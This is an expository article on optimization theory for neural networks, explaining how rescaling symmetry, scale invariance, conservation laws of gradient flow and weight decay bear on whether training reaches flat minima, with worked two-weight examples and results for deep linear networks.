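# Do homogeneous and scale-invariant network structures make gradient descent favour flat minima?

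## Network symmetries, flat minima and gradient flow

A neural network computes its output from an input and a long list of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs on the training examples are from the correct ones. Modern networks have so many weights that a great many settings reach the lowest loss, and the training algorithm reaches one of them. The algorithm has an implicit bias if it tends to reach some of these settings rather than others without being programmed to.

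The loss rises slowly as the weights move away from a flat minimum and steeply as they move away from a sharp one. *On the geometry of flat minima* (Josz, 2025) traces the idea to work by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in the 1990s and notes later reports that training deep networks tends to find flat minima. Researchers disagree about the separate question of whether networks at flat minima also predict better on new data.

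Many networks also have symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the network's function or loss unchanged. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey these symmetries and explain that their main geometric effect comes from continuous symmetries, which turn a single minimum into a connected set of minima. Flatness can vary along that set, even when the network computes the same function at every point.

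### Minima, sharpness and two kinds of descent

L(w) is the loss at the weight vector w, and a minimum is a point with no lower loss nearby. The gradient ∇L(w) is the vector of first derivatives. It points in the direction of steepest increase and is zero at a minimum. The Hessian ∇²L(w) is the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the curvature of the loss along every straight line through w. Its largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the largest of these curvatures. A flat minimum has low sharpness. Moving a small distance ε from a minimum raises the loss by at most about ½ × sharpness × ε².

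Gradient descent repeats the update w ← w − η∇L(w), where η is the step size, also called the learning rate, and ∇L(w) is the gradient of the loss over the full training set. Stochastic gradient descent, which is more common in practice, estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, which adds noise. Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as η goes to zero, a smooth path that obeys dw/dt = −∇L(w). Theorists use it because they can analyze it directly with calculus.

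The step size matters even in one dimension. The loss ½ax² has its minimum at 0 and sharpness a. Its gradient is ax, so one step of gradient descent with step size η turns x into (1 − ηa)x, and t steps turn it into (1 − ηa)ᵗx. If ηa is below 2, the factor 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, and x shrinks to zero. If ηa exceeds 2, the factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. The threshold is therefore a = 2/η. Gradient flow has no such threshold, since its solution, e^(−at)x, decays for every positive a.

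With many weights, the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so one steep direction is enough to cause divergence. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with a quadratic whose curvatures are 20 and 1. At η = 0.09, each step multiplies the steep coordinate by −0.8, and the method converges. At η = 0.11, the factor is −1.2, so the method diverges even though the shallow coordinate still converges.

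### The edge of stability

The loss of a real network is only approximately quadratic, and only near a given point, so training can cross the threshold without diverging. Cohen and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 images from the standard CIFAR-10 dataset with step size η = 0.01. Sharpness rose until it reached 2/η = 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the steepest direction and the loss spiked, but training recovered. After that, sharpness stayed at or just above 200 while the loss fell unevenly. This regime is now called the edge of stability. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through another run, sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only at the new threshold of 300. Under a close approximation to gradient flow, which has no such threshold, the sharpness of a larger image classifier rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

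In *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) report self-stabilization through the cubic terms of the loss as an explanation for the recovery. They add that noise from small batches usually keeps sharpness below 2/η. The value 2/η is specific to plain gradient descent. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, shifts it in a way that Cohen and colleagues calculated and confirmed. Prediction is harder for other optimizers, such as AdaGrad, which uses a separate step size for each weight. *The Road Taken*, a 2026 paper on optimizers at the edge of stability, reports that a ratio predicted to be 1 reached 1.42 for AdaGrad at η = 0.01 and 21.07 at η = 0.1.

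### Homogeneous networks and rescaling

The smallest network with a rescaling symmetry has one input x, one hidden unit and two weights, u and v: f(x) = v·ReLU(ux). ReLU returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for every positive c. Multiplying both weights by c therefore multiplies the output by c². A network is homogeneous of degree L if f(cθ) = c^L f(θ) for every positive c, where θ stands for all the weights, so this network is homogeneous of degree 2. The rescaling symmetry is that multiplying u by c and dividing v by c leaves the function unchanged.

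The same cancellation works at every hidden unit of a larger ReLU network. As Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015) pointed out in *Path-SGD*, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged. Biases, the constants that many networks add to each unit's input, break homogeneity, because scaling every parameter by c multiplies a last-layer bias by c but the rest of the output by c² or a higher power. The rescaling symmetry still holds if a unit's bias is scaled along with its incoming weights, and *Path-conditioned training* (2026) defines the symmetry in that form for ReLU networks of any layout. Linear networks, which have no ReLU between layers, have more symmetries, since any invertible matrix can multiply one layer if its inverse multiplies the next.

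Only some real architectures have an exact rescaling symmetry. Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, tested for it by rescaling the units of trained networks and recording the largest change in output. This change averaged about 10⁻¹⁴ or less, which is rounding error, for ReLU, for its variant leaky ReLU and for a convolutional image network. It averaged about 0.9 for networks with GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU. Networks with tanh units keep only a sign-flip symmetry, according to the catalogue of Zhao and colleagues. In transformers, the architecture behind language models, the query and key matrices of the attention layers enter through a product and so have an exact matrix symmetry like that of linear networks, but feedforward layers with GELU have no exact rescaling symmetry.

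The edge of stability does not depend on homogeneity or scale invariance. Cohen and colleagues observed it in a small tanh network, and *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) documents a GELU network whose sharpness settled near 4 at η = 0.5, where 2/η = 4. The step size alone can therefore limit sharpness in networks without positive rescaling.

### A curve of equivalent minima

Give the two-weight network a single training example, input 1 and target 1, and use the squared error. For positive u the loss is

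L(u, v) = ½(uv − 1)².

Josz calls this function, without the factor ½, the simplest neural network. Its minima form the smooth curve uv = 1, and such a set is called a manifold of minima. The Hessian has diagonal entries v² and u² and off-diagonal entries 2uv − 1, which equal 1 on the curve. The determinant there, u²v² − 1, is zero, so one eigenvalue is zero and the other is the sum of the diagonal entries, u² + v², which is the sharpness. The zero eigenvalue belongs to the direction along the curve, in which the loss does not change.

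| Minimum (u, v) | Output uv | Sharpness u² + v² | Stability threshold for η |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (2, 0.5) | 1 | 4.25 | 0.47 |
| (10, 0.1) | 1 | 100.01 | 0.02 |

The last column is 2 divided by the sharpness. All three points compute the same function, but their sharpness differs by up to a factor of fifty. At (10, 0.1) the steep direction is almost entirely along v, because u multiplies any change in v by ten. Since u² + v² = (u − v)² + 2uv, sharpness on the curve is at least 2, and it equals 2 only where the two weights are equal. The imbalance u² − v² measures how far a point is from equal weights, and gradient flow conserves it.

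Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this geometry to challenge the idea that flatness explains why networks predict well on new data. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, changing the weight matrices θ₁ and θ₂ to αθ₁ and θ₂/α leaves the loss unchanged but rescales the Hessian. Its entries for pairs of first-layer weights are multiplied by 1/α², those for pairs of second-layer weights are multiplied by α², and the mixed entries stay the same. At a minimum, a non-zero Hessian has at least one positive diagonal entry, and its largest eigenvalue is at least as large as any diagonal entry. A small enough α therefore makes the sharpness arbitrarily high if the positive entry belongs to the first layer, and a large enough α does so if it belongs to the second. So for every minimum with a non-zero Hessian, there is another minimum of arbitrarily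 high sharpness that makes the same predictions on every input, including new ones. A lower bound in *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) gives the same result for linear networks of any depth, where making the norm of one weight matrix small enough makes the sharpness arbitrarily high.

Other definitions of flatness have the same problem with rescaling. One measures the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays within some margin. For L(u, v) that region is a strip along the curve. Its width falls only as 1/u, so its area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues proved that this volume is infinite for every minimum of their network with non-zero layers, so the measure cannot rank these minima. Another definition uses the highest loss within a small ball around the minimum. With radius 0.1, the highest loss is about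 0.011 around (1, 1) but about 0.5 around (10, 0.1), because the second ball reaches v = 0, where the network outputs zero.

The objection is strong against using flatness to explain what a function will do on new data, but it leaves open where training ends up, because gradient descent is not invariant under the symmetry. Compare the points (1, 0.5) and (10, 0.05), both with output 0.5. One step at η = 0.1 moves the first to (1.025, 0.55), with output 0.56, and the second to (10.0025, 0.55), with output 5.5. Small weights receive large gradients, whereas a rescaling-invariant method would need the reverse. Neyshabur and colleagues saw the same effect in networks with two hidden layers of 4,000 units. They rescaled randomly chosen units without changing the starting function, then trained on four image datasets. Stochastic gradient descent and AdaGrad did far worse from the unbalanced start,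 often so badly that their errors fell outside the plotted range.

### Losses that ignore the size of the weights

Normalization layers, such as batch normalization, create a second kind of symmetry. For each unit, batch normalization subtracts the input's average over a batch of examples and divides by the standard deviation. Doubling the incoming weights doubles both the deviations from the average and the standard deviation, so the result is unchanged without any other layer having to compensate. A loss is scale-invariant if L(cw) = L(w) for every positive c.

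Rescaling the weights of a single unit that normalizes them can change the sharpness of a minimum without changing the output. Let the output be w·x/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, and take the input (1, 0) with target 0.6. The weights (0.6, 0.8), (6, 8) and (0.06, 0.08) all give 0.6, but their sharpness under the loss ½(output − 0.6)² is 0.64, 0.0064 and 64, respectively.

Differentiating L(cw) = L(w) with respect to w gives c∇L(cw) = ∇L(w), so ∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c. Differentiating again gives ∇²L(cw) = ∇²L(w)/c². The gradient therefore shrinks as 1/‖w‖ and the Hessian as 1/‖w‖², so making the weights ten times as long leaves the loss unchanged but divides the sharpness by 100. Differentiating with respect to c at c = 1 gives ∇L(w)·w = 0, which means the gradient is always perpendicular to the weights. By Pythagoras, a plain gradient step then makes the weights longer. Li and Arora (2019),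 in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning*, build their analysis on the gradient's scaling and its perpendicularity to the weights.

Ordinary sharpness is thus useless for comparing minima here, even more so than under rescaling. It is at least 2 on the curve uv = 1, but ranges from infinity down to zero along a ray of scale-invariant minima. In *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers*, Lyu, Li and Arora (2022) remove the ambiguity by scaling the weights to length one and measuring the Hessian's largest eigenvalue at the resulting point, w/‖w‖. This spherical sharpness is 0.64 for all three settings above.

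The length of the weights still affects gradient descent. A step changes their direction by roughly η‖∇L(w)‖/‖w‖, and for a fixed direction the gradient is proportional to 1/‖w‖, so the effective learning rate for the direction is about η/‖w‖². The stability condition keeps the same form with this rate, since sharpness equals 2/η exactly when spherical sharpness equals 2 divided by η/‖w‖². Weight decay shrinks the weights by a small fraction at every step. This shrinking by itself doesn't change what a scale-invariant network computes, but it raises the effective learning rate.

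Networks with normalization layers are often not exactly scale invariant. The output layer usually isn't, although Li and Arora cite work in which freezing that layer at random values did no harm. Transformers depart further from scale invariance. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attribute this to paths that skip past the normalized blocks, learnable gains inside the normalization, activations that are not homogeneous, and the embedding and output layers. They trained pairs of language models with different learning rates and weight norms but the same effective learning rate, which for the optimizers they used is η/‖w‖. Across 26 comparisons, the median gap between loss curves was 0.0025, whereas changing only the random seed in one reference setup produced gaps above 0.01. Scale invariance alone cannot explain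 this close agreement, because in a version without normalization of the attention queries and keys, fixing the learnable gains brought the model nearer to exact scale invariance but widened the gap from 0.0052 to 0.0184.

### Which symmetry, which algorithm, which flatness

Whether gradient descent favours flat minima is a different question for each symmetry. Rescaling connects minima that compute the same function but differ in sharpness, so the question is where among them training stops. Under scale invariance, position along a ray depends only on weight length, so the remaining question is which direction training reaches, and different directions generally compute different functions.

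The algorithm matters as much. Gradient flow can settle at a minimum of any sharpness, but gradient descent with step size η is unstable at minima sharper than 2/η. At η = 0.5 this threshold is 4, so the minimum (1, 1) is stable and (2, 0.5) is not. Weight decay and batch noise also affect training, and their effects are easy to mistake for effects of the symmetry.

There is also no agreed measure of flatness. Some theorems use the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and others its trace, the sum of all eigenvalues. The two are equal on the curve uv = 1 but not in general. For example, a minimum with eigenvalues 6, 6 and 6 is flatter than one with 10, 0 and 0 by the first measure but sharper by the second. Josz notes that at some minima of ReLU networks the slope of the loss has a kink, so the Hessian does not exist. Josz also gives the example x₂² + x₁²x₂⁴, which has sharpness 2 at every minimum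 (the points with x₂ = 0), although its fourth-order growth makes the origin the flattest. Gradient descent with slowly shrinking steps goes to the origin.

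## What gradient flow conserves in symmetric networks

Gradient flow has no step size and no noise, so it isolates the effect of a symmetry. Any bias toward flat minima would have to come from the loss surface or the starting weights. Rescaling symmetry and scale invariance each force gradient flow to keep some quantity constant. Under rescaling, that quantity differs between the flat and sharp copies of a minimum, so the flow cannot move from one copy to another.

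### Rescaling and the imbalance

Take one hidden unit of a ReLU network, with incoming weights a and outgoing weights b. The rescaling symmetry is L(ca, b/c) = L(a, b) for every positive c, with all other weights unchanged. Let p and q be the gradients of the loss with respect to a and b. Differentiating both sides with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives

a·p − b·q = 0.

Under gradient flow, a moves with velocity −p and b with velocity −q. So ‖a‖² changes at the rate −2a·p and ‖b‖² at the rate −2b·q. These rates are equal, so the imbalance ‖a‖² − ‖b‖² never changes.

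This derivation follows Arjevani and Field (2019), who point out in *On the Principle of Least Symmetry Breaking in Shallow ReLU Models* that it works for any function with the same invariance. Du, Hu and Lee (2018) had earlier derived the law using the chain rule in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*. If z is the unit's total input, φ(z) its output and s the rate at which the loss changes with that output, then b·q = sφ(z) and a·p = sφ′(z)z. These are equal whenever φ′(z)z = φ(z), which is true of linear, ReLU and leaky ReLU units, even at the kink z = 0, where both sides are zero whatever slope one assigns.

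The law holds for any depth, any dataset and any differentiable loss on the outputs. Summed over a layer, it implies that the difference between the squared norms of adjacent layers is also constant. For convolutional networks, where units share weights, Du and colleagues proved only this layer-wide version. Two consecutive layers W₁ and W₂ with no nonlinearity between them obey a stronger law: every entry of the matrix W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ stays constant.

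Rescaling therefore does not make gradient flow favour flat minima. Suppose (a, b) is a minimum with both vectors non-zero. Its rescaled copies (ca, b/c) are also minima, with imbalance c²‖a‖² − ‖b‖²/c². As c goes from zero to infinity, the imbalance rises steadily from minus infinity to plus infinity, so each value belongs to exactly one copy. A flow that starts with a given imbalance can reach only the copy with that imbalance, whether it is the flattest or one of the arbitrarily sharp ones that Dinh and colleagues constructed. In a network with one hidden layer, the argument applies to each unit separately.

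### The start decides

The two-weight loss ½(uv − 1)² shows the whole process. Write h = u² − v² for the imbalance and p = uv for the output. Gradient flow changes p at the rate −(p − 1)(u² + v²), which always pushes it towards 1. Squaring out the terms gives (u² + v²)² = h² + 4p². Since u² + v² is the sharpness on the curve of minima, where p = 1, a flow with imbalance h ends at sharpness

√(h² + 4).

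*Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) gives √(h² + 4y²) for a general target y instead of 1. If h is not zero, u² + v² never drops below |h|, so p approaches 1 exponentially fast and the flow converges to a minimum from every starting point.

| Start (u, v) | Imbalance h | Sharpness at start | End (u, v) | Sharpness at end |
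|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.1) | 0.03 | 0.99 | (1.01, 0.99) | 2.0002 |
| (3, 3) | 0 | 26 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | 4.24 | (2.06, 0.49) | 4.47 |
| (10, 0.05) | 99.9975 | 100 | (10.00, 0.10) | 100.02 |

Gradient flow from (2, 0) ends at a minimum with more than twice the lowest possible sharpness, and sharpness increases along the way. Flow from (3, 3) ends at the flattest minimum despite the large starting weights, because they are equal. Small starting weights also lead close to the flattest minimum, because their imbalance must be small. The next section covers how far these results extend to real regression and classification problems.

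The subtitle of the paper by Du and colleagues, "Layers are Automatically Balanced", needs some care, because gradient flow conserves the differences between squared layer norms. They trained a three-layer ReLU network with small steps on 1,000 data points, starting from squared layer norms of about 10, 1 and 0.1. After 10,000 steps these norms were 55.50, 45.65 and 45.46. The ratio between the first two fell from 10 to about 1.2 because both grew, while their difference went from about 9 to 9.85. The difference between the second and third did shrink, from about 0.9 to 0.2, which can happen with finite steps but not under gradient flow.

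The conservation law therefore rules out one explanation of flat minima, that gradient flow finds them by moving from a sharp copy of a minimum to a flat one. The flow may still end at a flat minimum, because common starting weights may already have a small imbalance. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) uses the same law to show that, for models whose weights jointly represent a tensor, a start with the smallest weight norm for its tensor keeps that property throughout gradient flow. The law also applies only to minima connected by rescaling, so the imbalance alone does not decide between minima that compute different functions.

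Weight decay breaks the conservation law even in continuous time. Decay of strength λ adds −λa and −λb to the velocities of a and b, so the imbalance shrinks as e^(−2λt). With λ = 0.01, the flow from (2, 0) first settles near (2.06, 0.49) and then drifts along the curve of minima until it is close to (1, 1). The imbalance takes about 230 units of time to fall from 4 to 0.04. This is a real preference for the flat end of the curve, caused by the decay rather than the symmetry.

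### Scale invariance and the weight norm

For a scale-invariant loss, the gradient is perpendicular to the weights. Gradient flow changes ‖w‖² at the rate −2w·∇L(w), which is therefore zero, and the length of the weights is constant. The flow slides over a sphere whose radius the starting weights set. The direction θ = w/‖w‖ obeys

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)/‖w‖²,

so the length affects only the speed. Two starts that point the same way but have different lengths trace the same path of directions and end at the same function.

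Rescaled copies of a ReLU unit have different imbalances, but a weight vector of any given norm can point in any direction. Gradient flow is still not driven toward directions with low spherical sharpness, because the gradient vanishes at every minimum and a flow that approaches one stops there. Consider the scale-invariant loss ½(w₁w₂)²/‖w‖⁴ with three weights. Every unit vector with w₁ = 0 is a minimum, with spherical sharpness w₂², which ranges from 0 to 1. A start close to (0, 0.6, 0.8) ends close to it, at a spherical sharpness of about 0.36. Almost every start with w₃ = 0 ends at spherical sharpness 1, the highest value among the minima, because the flow never leaves the plane w₃ = 0.

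One might expect weight decay to help here, as it does under rescaling. It adds −λw to the velocity, which points along w and so leaves the direction alone. The squared length now shrinks as e^(−2λt)‖w₀‖², where w₀ is the starting point, and the equation for θ becomes

dθ/dt = −(e^(2λt)/‖w₀‖²) ∇L(θ).

The factor in front is positive and depends only on time, so rescaling time to τ = (e^(2λt) − 1)/(2λ‖w₀‖²) turns the equation into dθ/dτ = −∇L(θ), which contains no weight decay. Without decay, the same equation holds with τ = t/‖w₀‖². Since τ goes to infinity in both cases, both flows follow the same path of directions to the same limit. The flow with decay follows it faster. With λ = 0.01 and a starting length of 1, it reaches τ ≈ 1.1 million at t = 500, about 2,200 times the value of 500 without decay.

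Lyu and colleagues make this point about decay, crediting Li and Arora, and add that gradient flow may converge to any zero-loss solution. Their example is linear regression with batch normalization and more weights than training examples, where many linear models fit the data exactly. Gradient descent with weight decay behaves differently on the same problem, however small its learning rate, for reasons covered in a later section.

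### How many quantities gradient flow conserves

In larger networks the minima form surfaces of many dimensions, and conserved quantities act as coordinates on them. *Symmetries, Flat Minima, and the Conserved Quantities of Gradient Flow* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2022) shows that moving from one minimum to another by a symmetry generally changes the values of the conserved quantities. Knowing those values at the start of training therefore narrows down where the flow can end, to a degree that depends on the number of conserved quantities.

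A continuous symmetry gives a direction at each point along which the loss does not change, and gradient flow moves perpendicular to it. A conserved quantity exists only if those directions are the gradient of some function. For rescaling, the direction at (u, v) is (u, −v), which is the gradient of ½(u² − v²). For a rotation, the direction is (−v, u), and no function has this gradient because its value would have to keep rising around a closed circle.

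Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) generalize this in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, showing that every independent conservation law comes from an independent symmetry, but some symmetries yield no law. Their example, a two-layer linear network with 2×2 matrices, has four independent symmetries but only three conserved quantities, because the rotation yields none. For a linear network with k hidden units, where k is at most the larger of the input and output sizes, Zhao and colleagues count k² dimensions of symmetry-related minima but only k(k + 1)/2 conserved quantities.

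Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, show how to count exactly the independent conservation laws that hold for every dataset. Their method starts with all the directions in which the gradient could point for some data, then adds the directions the weights can reach by alternating short moves, as a car that cannot move sideways still gets into a parking space. The number of independent laws is the number of weights minus the number of independent directions in this enlarged set. A two-layer ReLU network with r hidden units has r independent laws, one imbalance per unit. Rescaling also has r independent directions, so the imbalances determine a single rescaled copy of each minimum.

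Linear networks have too few conserved quantities to identify a single minimum, and minima that share the same values can differ in sharpness. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, trained to multiply the first input by 1 and the second by 4. The loss is ½‖UV − M‖², where V holds the incoming weights, U the outgoing weights and M is the target matrix. In solution A, hidden unit 1 carries the first input with weights 1.82 in and 0.55 out, and hidden unit 2 carries the second with 2 in and 2 out. In solution B, hidden unit 1 carries the second input with 2.40 in and 1.66 out, and hidden unit 2 carries the first with 1 in and 1 out. Both solutions compute the same function and have the same three conserved quantities, with imbalances of 3 and 0 and a cross term of 0. The sharpness, which here is the largest squared incoming weight plus the largest squared outgoing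 weight, is 8 for A and 8.54 for B.

The laws can still be informative when they do not single out a minimum. Nguyen and Montúfar show that when a two-layer linear network learns to multiply its input by a constant, the starting values of the conserved quantities determine the singular values of the learned matrices, which measure how much each matrix stretches space along its main directions. They also establish that the complete set of laws for an attention layer consists, for each head, of the entries of QᵀQ − KᵀK and VᵀV − OᵀO, where Q, K, V and O are the query, key, value and output matrices. In a language model that they trained by stochastic gradient descent, the laws held approximately while the model learned, but the approximation could worsen for some blocks of weights over a long run.

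In practice, the values of the conserved quantities depend on how people choose the starting weights, so this choice influences which minima training reaches. Zhao and colleagues report that common initialization methods confine these quantities to a small range, and training therefore reaches only a small part of each connected set of minima. In their experiments, the conserved quantities also affected the eigenvalues of the Hessian at the end of training.

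Exact conservation also depends on the training algorithm. With momentum, the search for conservation laws has to include the velocity of the weights and the elapsed time (*Keep the Momentum*, 2024). Finite steps also break the laws, and *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) finds that, for products of weights, the resulting change is towards flatter regions of the loss.

### A different flow that does flatten

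Conserved quantities can help locate flat minima, even though gradient flow does not favour them. Josz develops this idea using a definition of flatness that needs no Hessian. For a point x and a radius r, take the largest change in the loss within distance r of x. One point is flatter than another if this change is smaller for every sufficiently small r, and a minimum is flat if no nearby minimum is flatter. Among smooth minima, lower sharpness means flatter, and higher-order terms can break ties. The definition also applies at the kinks of ReLU networks. It does not answer Dinh and colleagues' objection, since rescaled copies of a minimum still differ in flatness. *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent* (2026) uses the definition to connect flatness with stability.

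Let c be a quantity that gradient flow on the loss conserves. Its gradient is perpendicular to the gradient of the loss, so gradient flow on c also keeps the loss constant. Josz proves that the loss becomes flatter along this flow if the second derivative of c along the gradient of the loss is at most −ω for some positive ω. If the flow starts from a smooth local minimum, the sharpness falls at least as fast as e^(−ωt).

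The proof runs the flow backwards, so that c increases. As two nearby points with different losses move along this reversed flow, each point's loss stays the same, but the curvature condition brings the points closer together. The same difference in loss then occurs over a shorter distance, so the surface gets steeper. When c decreases instead, the points spread apart and the surface gets flatter.

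In the two-weight example, when the flow descends h = u² − v², u shrinks as e^(−2t) and v grows as e^(2t). The product uv stays at 1, so the point moves along the curve of minima. Starting from (10, 0.1), it reaches (3.68, 0.27) at t = 0.5, and the sharpness drops from 100 to 13.6. At t = 1.15 it reaches (1, 1). From there on the curvature condition fails, and continuing the flow would increase the sharpness. Descending h² avoids this because that flow stops at balance, where h = 0. For a scale-invariant loss, the corresponding flow only increases the norm of the weights, which lowers ordinary sharpness and leaves spherical sharpness unchanged.

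The flow in the theorem decreases c at constant loss, unlike the gradient flow that trains a network, which decreases the loss and conserves c. The theorem describes the shape of the set of minima, and it is relevant to training only when something else lowers c, as weight decay does under rescaling.

Josz completely describes the flat minima of the matrix factorization loss ‖XY − M‖², even when X and Y have more hidden units than the rank of M requires. A minimum is flat exactly when X and Y both have spectral norm √‖M‖, where the spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. Every flat minimum is also globally flat, and descending the squared size of the imbalance matrix leads from any global minimum to a flat one.

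Flat minima therefore need not be balanced. In solution A above, both matrices have spectral norm 2, which is √4, so A is flat although one of its units has an imbalance of 3. Earlier papers had disagreed on whether flat minima are balanced, and *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) traces such conflicts to how flatness is measured. If flatness means the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, equal spectral norms are necessary but balance is not. If it means a scaled version of the trace, the flat minima are exactly the balanced ones. The ordinary trace of the Hessian is about 23.2 at solution A and 20 at a balanced solution, while the largest eigenvalue is 8 at both.

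## Gradient flow from small initial weights in regression and classification

Gradient flow conserves the imbalance, so small initial weights in the two-weight example lead close to the flattest minimum. In *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima*, Marion and Chizat extend this to linear networks of any depth. They prove that gradient flow from small weights, or from weights close to the identity matrix, ends with a sharpness within a constant factor of the lowest possible. The usual classification losses have no minimum, so classification needs separate treatment.

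### How flat a minimum can be

A linear network of depth L multiplies its input by weight matrices W₁, …, W_L. With a single output, the product of these matrices is a row of coefficients w, and the network makes the same predictions as a linear regression with coefficients w. The loss is the mean squared error (1/n)‖y − Xw‖², where the n rows of X hold the inputs and y holds the targets. This loss omits the factor ½ used in the two-weight example, so every sharpness is twice as large.

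The simplest case is a network whose layers are single numbers, which Mulayoff and Michaeli (2020), in *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks*, use as a warm-up. Take one example with input 1 and target τ. The output is w₁w₂⋯w_L, and at a minimum its derivative with respect to w_k is τ/w_k. The Hessian there is twice the outer product of the vector of these derivatives with itself, so the sharpness is

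2τ²(1/w₁² + … + 1/w_L²).

With the product of the weights fixed at τ, the sharpness is smallest when all the weights have the same magnitude, |τ|^(1/L), where it equals 2L|τ|^(2−2/L). For τ = 1, the sharpness of the flattest minimum rises from 4 at depth 2 to 20 at depth 10, because each extra layer adds a weight whose perturbation changes the output.

Marion and Chizat prove the general version. Every minimizer of a linear network of depth L with one output has sharpness of at least

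2‖w*‖^(2−2/L) · L · a.

Here w* is the best-fitting coefficient vector, or the shortest one if several fit equally well. The number a measures how much the inputs vary along w*. It equals uᵀΣu, where u = w*/‖w*‖ and Σ = XᵀX/n is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Sharpness is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move, so the rate along any single direction is a lower bound. The proof uses a direction that changes every layer at once and combines the layers' contributions with the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means.

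The bound is nearly tight. One can construct a minimizer with sharpness at most 2‖w*‖^(2−2/L)·√((2L−1)Λ² + (L−1)²a²), where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of Σ. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, then a = Λ, the square root equals La, and the two bounds coincide. For any fixed dataset, their ratio tends to 1 as the network gets deeper.

Gradient descent has no stable minimizer when the step size η exceeds 2 divided by the lowest possible sharpness. This threshold is about 1/(‖w*‖^(2−2/L)La), so it falls roughly as 1/L. When Marion and Chizat trained networks of several depths, learning succeeded below the threshold and failed above it.

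### What the flattest minima have in common

Mulayoff and Michaeli characterize the flattest minima when the network has several outputs and the data are white, meaning that Σ is the identity matrix. They prove that these minima have sharpness 2Lσ^(2−2/L), where σ is the spectral norm of the matrix T that the network has to learn. This agrees with the bound above when there is one output.

Let v be the input direction that T stretches most. At every flattest minimum, each layer stretches the signal that starts as v by a factor of exactly σ^(1/L), so after k layers it has grown by a factor of σ^(k/L). The signal enters each layer along one of that layer's singular vectors. No other input can grow by more than a factor of √L·σ^(k/L) in the first k layers. Minima in general have no such limit, because one layer can amplify signals a thousandfold if a later layer shrinks them again.

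Conversely, they prove that a minimum is one of the flattest if every layer has spectral norm σ^(1/L). This condition fixes only each layer's largest singular value, so the flattest minima can have full-rank layers and, like solution A in the previous section, need not be balanced.

### Gradient flow from small weights

For small starting weights, Marion and Chizat prove that the sharpness S at the end of gradient flow satisfies

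1 ≤ S/S_min ≤ 4Λ/λ,

where S_min is the lowest sharpness of any minimizer and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. The ratio Λ/λ is the condition number of the data. Neither the depth nor the width of the network appears in the bound.

The proof starts from the conservation law for linear layers, which keeps W_{k+1}ᵀW_{k+1} − W_kW_kᵀ constant. Let ε combine the squared norms of the starting layers and the mismatches between adjacent ones. Making all the starting weights ten times smaller divides ε by 100. Throughout training, ε controls the shape of the layers in three ways.

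First, each layer stays close to rank one. The last layer is a single row, so it has only one non-zero singular value. The conservation law fixes the difference between the squared norms of adjacent layers and almost fixes the difference between their largest squared singular values. By induction from the last layer, the squares of all but the largest singular value in any layer therefore add up to at most ε. Second, the largest squared singular values of any two layers differ by at most ε. Third, adjacent layers align. The conservation law implies that layer k + 1 stretches the main output direction of layer k almost as much as it can stretch any vector. That direction must then be close to the main input direction of layer k + 1, and the squared cosine of the angle between them is at least 1 − ε/s², where s is the largest singular value of layer k + 1.

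Marion and Chizat use a lower bound on the gradient to show that the flow also reaches a minimum. The gradient for the first layer is small only if the fit is already good or the product of the later layers is small. If the first layer is large, the later layers are also large, and because they are aligned, so is their product. If the first layer is small, the product of the later layers must still be large, because by then the loss is below that of a network with all weights zero, so the product of all the layers cannot be near zero. In both cases the squared gradient is at least a constant times the excess loss, so the loss falls exponentially to its minimum.

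At that minimum the product of the layers is w*, and the layers have nearly equal norms and line up, so each one's largest singular value is close to ‖w*‖^(1/L). The proof places it between (‖w*‖/2)^(1/L) and (2‖w*‖)^(1/L), which gives a sharpness of at most 8LΛ‖w*‖^(2−2/L). Dividing by the lower bound on S_min, with a at least λ, gives the factor 4Λ/λ. The 4 comes from loose bounds in the proof. As the starting weights shrink towards zero, the end point approaches the minimizer that Marion and Chizat constructed for their upper bound on S_min, which is exactly the flattest for white data.

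### What the theorem assumes

The result requires a linear network with one output. With several outputs, the last layer has more than one row, and the argument for rank one fails. The data must have more examples than input dimensions and an invertible covariance matrix. All minimizers then compute the same function, so the result has no bearing on how well the network predicts new data. The starting loss must not exceed the loss with all weights at zero, and the starting gradient must be nonzero. Setting one layer to zero and drawing the others at random satisfies both conditions.

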